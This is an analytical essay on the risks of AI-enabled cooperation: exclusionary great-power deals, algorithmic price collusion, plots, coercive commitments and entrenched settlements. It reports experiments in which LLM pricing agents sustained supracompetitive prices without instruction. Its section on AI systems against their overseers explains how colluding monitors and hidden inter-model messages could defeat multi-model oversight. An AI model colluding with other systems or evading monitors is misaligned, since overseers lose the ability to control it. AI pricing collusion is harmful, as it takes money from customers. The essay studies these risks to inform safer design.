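In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman calls the November summit in Shenzhen, which Russia's president also attended, "Yalta 2.0". At Yalta in 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled much of Poland's future with no Poles present. Rachman thinks smaller nations already depend dangerously on the great powers, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) complains that the rest of the world, including Europe, had no part in the Washington talks in September. The dialogue announced there is between the American and Chinese governments alone, and Berkowitz reports that it was due to meet by November.

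These are opinion pieces, and Rachman says that nothing significant was agreed in Shenzhen. So far they show that other countries are missing from the talks, but they don't show that the talks have hurt those countries.

Whether a deal would hurt outsiders depends on what it limits. Suppose the United States and China can each supply a third country with AI that costs 20 to provide and is worth 100 to the buyer. If they compete, the price falls to about 20 and the buyer gains 80. If they agree not to undercut each other, they can charge 90, and the buyer gains only 10. Now suppose the rivalry also carries a 30% risk of a catastrophe that would end the trade and leave the third country with a loss of 500. Its expected payoff under competition is 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 500 = −94. A deal that raised the price to 90 but cut the risk to 20% would leave it slightly better off, at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 500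 = −92. An unfair agreement can therefore be good for outsiders if it makes AI much safer, but is likely to be bad for them if it mostly restricts who gets AI.

Weaker states could also use the same tools. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some real choice. A group of twenty governments has 190 bilateral relationships to manage, compared with one between two governments, so software that quickly finds common positions could help the larger group more, though it would not give them chips or frontier models to bargain with.

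### Companies against their customers

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to set rents, and that some of its features limited price cuts. Rico (2025) reports that critics called this "algorithmic collusion". Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a final consent judgment covering one of the landlords.

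The alleged arrangement worked much like an AI mediator, with rivals giving private information to shared software that proposed terms that suited them. Prosecutors could demand RealPage's records, but if landlords bargained through a sealed system that deleted everything, prosecutors would have little to examine except the rents.

AI agents may not need a mediator to keep prices high. Two shops can use the same rule that sustains restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with each keeping its prices high until the other cuts them. The payoffs can be the same in both cases because they cover only the two players and leave out the effect on customers.

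*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which AI agents charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. The agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected rivals to retaliate. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such collusion depends on the sellers being alike. Their "patient" agents aimed for long-run profit.

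| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was therefore fragile in some respects, but a difference in model size barely reduced it, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers did even better than two, which is worrying in a field with as few leading companies as AI. There is also some evidence from real markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a study of German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms much simpler than today's AI agents raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

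AI developers could also collude, and discussing safety would give them a legitimate reason to meet. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* warns that coordination tools could help AI companies work together against the interests of everyone else. A joint slowdown could make the world safer and also let the companies charge more for the models they already have. The worry behind the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit is reasonable, though the lawsuit itself may be weak. Outsiders could judge such an agreement more easily if it limited only dangerous work and left the companies free to compete on price.

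### Easier plots

Forethought also lists crime rings and coup plots among the possible abuses. A plotter today has to approach people one at a time, and any of them may go to the police. If each of 20 officers has a 10% chance of reporting the plotter, the chance that none of them does is about 12%. A confidential matching service could remove much of this risk to the plotter. Each officer would privately tell the service what they were willing to do, and it would reveal names only if enough officers were willing.

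Criminals struggle to cooperate because they can't ask a court to enforce their deals. Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that the Mafia became powerful by solving this problem with social codes and careful screening of members. Dafoe and colleagues note that cryptocurrencies, hidden websites and reputation systems already partly solve it for online criminals. AI would help them further if it could check a stranger's record and hold the payment until both sides had delivered.

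The same matching service could help citizens find allies and organise against a dictator, which tyrants have long tried to prevent. Letting officials read what people tell the service would enable government surveillance, but hiding it from everyone would also protect people plotting a coup. Forethought suggests filters on who can see which data, but admits that it doesn't know how best to solve the problem. Most of these tools don't exist yet, and a successful coup would still need soldiers or weapons as well as secrecy.

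### Threats that work

Someone who can make a binding promise can often also make a binding threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, says the abilities that parties need to honour a good agreement could also help them coerce others.

Criminals sometimes benefit when their victims can trust their promises. Suppose hackers lock a hospital's data, which is worth 100 to the hospital, and demand 40 to release it. The hospital should pay only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the hackers will keep their word. Software that released the data automatically on payment would remove this doubt, so more victims would pay and more hackers would attempt these attacks.

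Threats between states often fail because carrying them out would hurt both sides. In the earlier example, A threatened B with harm worth 100 unless B made a concession worth 30, and B refused because it doubted the threat. If A hands the decision to an AI system that will certainly carry out the threat if B refuses, and B can verify this, A could demand a concession worth 90 and B would still do better by giving in.

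The Soviet Union built something similar for deterrence. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. This made retaliation more credible, but would have left little chance to stop a launch after a false alarm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* compares Perimeter with an accident in 2003, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but trusted it.

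B could protect itself by committing first to ignore all threats. A can foresee this and hurry to commit to carrying out its threat before B commits. Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 as a commitment race. If both sides commit at about the same time, A's system carries out the threat even though it can no longer achieve anything.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. This seems right, because a party would not willingly sign a contract that only exposed it to threats. However, another party could use an existing threat to make it sign. Developers also can't easily build an agent that can bind itself to a treaty but not to an ultimatum.

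### AI systems against their overseers

Many plans for controlling advanced AI use some AI systems to watch others. One model does the work, another checks it, and several may vote on whether an action is safe. Dafoe explained to 80,000 Hours that this can work even if every model is somewhat untrustworthy, because a model that would misbehave can't coordinate with the rest. If the models learn to cooperate, the protection fails, because two colluding overseers out of three can approve any action even if the third is trustworthy.

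*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites experiments showing that language models can pass each other hidden messages without an equally capable overseer noticing, and that more capable models are better at it. Blocking messages might not prevent collusion, since copies of the same model may make the same choice without communicating. An overseer that is a copy of the model it watches might therefore be the easiest for that model to collude with.

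Using different kinds of models should help prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that AI pricing agents could sustain collusion with a smaller language model but not with a simpler type of learning algorithm. Pricing is a very different task from oversight, so this only hints that a smaller model of the same kind may be a poor overseer.

Collusion between AI systems is also a danger for treaties. If American and Chinese AI systems can cooperate well enough to design a joint enforcer, they may also be able to design one that serves them instead of either government. Each government would be watching for favouritism towards the other and could miss a flaw that favoured neither. Dafoe thinks collusion is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of the research programme. He still supports the programme because he thinks global coordination matters so much, but he wants researchers to investigate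 this risk first.

### Settlements that never end

In 1787 the framers of the American constitution agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and that even an amendment could not change this. Southern states had enough power to demand the clause, while enslaved people had no say. The clause expired after 20 years, and a civil war and later amendments ended slavery. An AI enforcer might hold people to such a bargain indefinitely.

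A settlement has to satisfy only those who could otherwise disrupt it. In the example of the prize worth 200, adding a third party, C, that would win nothing in a contest does not change the bargaining range between A and B. They can divide the whole prize between themselves, and C can make no threat or concession that would change their minds. Even if C grew stronger later, an enforcer that controls the weapons could prevent it from using that strength to renegotiate.

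Small agreements could also grow into a permanent one quite quickly. Once the main powers all accept a division between them, each has reason to protect it from future challenge. Earlier empires and alliances weakened as leaders died and rivals rose, but an AI enforcer without rivals might keep the terms in place long after everyone who agreed to them had died.

AI could also help leaders make deals that serve themselves rather than their countries. A president's AI delegate could be loyal to the nation, to the office or to the president personally, and it would make different deals in each case. Rulers have usually had to share some of what they gain, because they need soldiers to fight and workers to pay taxes. If AI does most of these jobs, two leaders whose systems are loyal to them personally could agree to protect each other's rule and keep most of the benefits.

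An expiry date on a deal would help only if people outside the deal still had some power when it expired. It would be safer to require consent from legislatures and courts at the start, and to give the enforcer no authority over a country's internal politics. Both conditions would make a deal harder to reach, and leaders who wanted to entrench themselves would be the least likely to accept them.

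### Is more cooperative skill good on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues start from the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually make people better off overall. Dafoe thinks this is probably true but worth questioning. The case for it includes two theoretical arguments, a historical argument, and an analogy with trade.

The simplest argument for better cooperation is that cooperation always benefits the people who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. If everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct gains should often outweigh the side effects. Price-fixing is an exception. Suppose eight customers value a product at 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 10, and it costs 2 to make. If competition keeps the price at 2, the customers gain 36 in total. If the sellers agree to charge 6, they make a profit of 20, but the customers' gain falls by 26, to 10. The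 argument is therefore fairly good for agreements that create something new, such as safer AI, but poor for agreements that mainly take from someone else.

Another argument is that gains in coercion tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperation add up. Two chess players who both train hard gain little advantage over each other, and the balance between two states may hardly change if both get better at making and resisting threats. When both get better at cooperating, each benefits from having a more skilled partner. This partly answers the worry about threats between equals. But a strong state could still coerce a weak one that gets the technology later, and Forethought expects wealthy actors to have an advantage if the tools need a lot of computing power. Accidents also remain possible, and a single failure of automated deterrence could outweigh the decades of restraint by nuclear-armed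 leaders that Dafoe and colleagues point to.

Dafoe compares cooperation with trade. When two people start trading, someone who used to do business with one of them may lose out, but he argues that global trade eventually benefits almost everyone because each trading partner looks for the role that suits it best. This is a good reply to some worries about exclusion, since a country left out of one deal can look for another if it has something others want. The analogy is weaker if AI can do nearly all the work that a country's people used to sell. It is also of little help with collusion, since trade works well partly because the law forbids sellers to fix prices.

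The historical argument is that people have become better at cooperating over the centuries and their lives have generally improved. Dafoe and colleagues trace the pattern back to biology, where single cells gave rise to complex organisms and then to societies. They suggest that large, inclusive groups have tended to do better than small parasitic ones. This is some reason to expect criminals and plotters to lose to the wider society, which can use the same tools against them.

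But a group's success may not improve its members' lives. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that the typical person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time after the agricultural revolution, even as societies grew larger. Dafoe and colleagues also acknowledge that competition between groups drove much of this progress. Badly run states lost people and territory to better-run ones. A single permanent political settlement would remove that pressure, so the historical record gives little reason to worry less about entrenchment.

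Animals are the clearest example of a group harmed as others got better at cooperating. Wiblin noted that some people think the suffering on factory farms outweighs everything humans have gained in the industrial era. He thought this might be an unusual case, since pigs and cows can't negotiate with humans at all. Dafoe replied that it could be a warning for humans, because AI systems might come to cooperate with each other at a speed and in a vocabulary that people can't follow. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar concern about people who are less able to use the new tools.

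Unlike animals, people could send AI delegates to speak for them. But a delegate is not much use to someone who has nothing to offer and no way to resist. Animals have some legal protection because enough humans care about them. People without bargaining power might likewise have to depend on the values of those who have it, or of the AI systems that act for them, and arguments from mutual gain can't remove that dependence.

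### Building only the tools that help the public

Many researchers in the field therefore want to be selective. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* argues for improving only those skills that reliably make society better off. Forethought favours tools that help the public defend itself, such as open systems for group decisions and software that shows how a proposed constitution or treaty might let someone seize power. That software would help defend against entrenchment if everyone had it, but a small group that had it alone could use it to find loopholes to exploit.

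Dafoe and colleagues also suggest reputation systems and hardware that verifies what a device has observed, which make honesty easier without helping deception much. A channel for non-binding messages may also be fairly safe, because a party that finds it harmful can stop listening.

It is hard to know how far this selection can go. *Back-fire Risks*, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, teaches that essentially every ability to influence others can do both good and harm. Understanding what another party wants helps both mediators and blackmailers, and punishment can enforce fair or unfair rules. The course also says that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. Its example of a technology worth developing early is the seat belt, but people might not have seen the need for one before the first car accidents.

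Companies would build these tools even if careful developers refused to work on them, but careful developers can influence which versions arrive first and who gets them. However, a treaty between the United States and China may need confidential tools, which are the most dangerous kind. The inspector that forgets and the sealed box are useful because outsiders can't see inside them, which would also make them useful to a cartel.

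One possible safeguard is to keep the bargaining secret but publish every settlement. A treaty on AI has to be public enough for legislatures to approve it and inspectors to enforce it, whereas a price-fixing deal or a coup plot fails once people know about it. Mediation services could agree to publish the settlements they produce, and regulators could forbid competing companies to use services that don't. Criminals would look for private versions, so police would still be needed. Publication would do less for a country that a treaty leaves out. The country could object to the terms, but that would help only if the parties cared about its objections.
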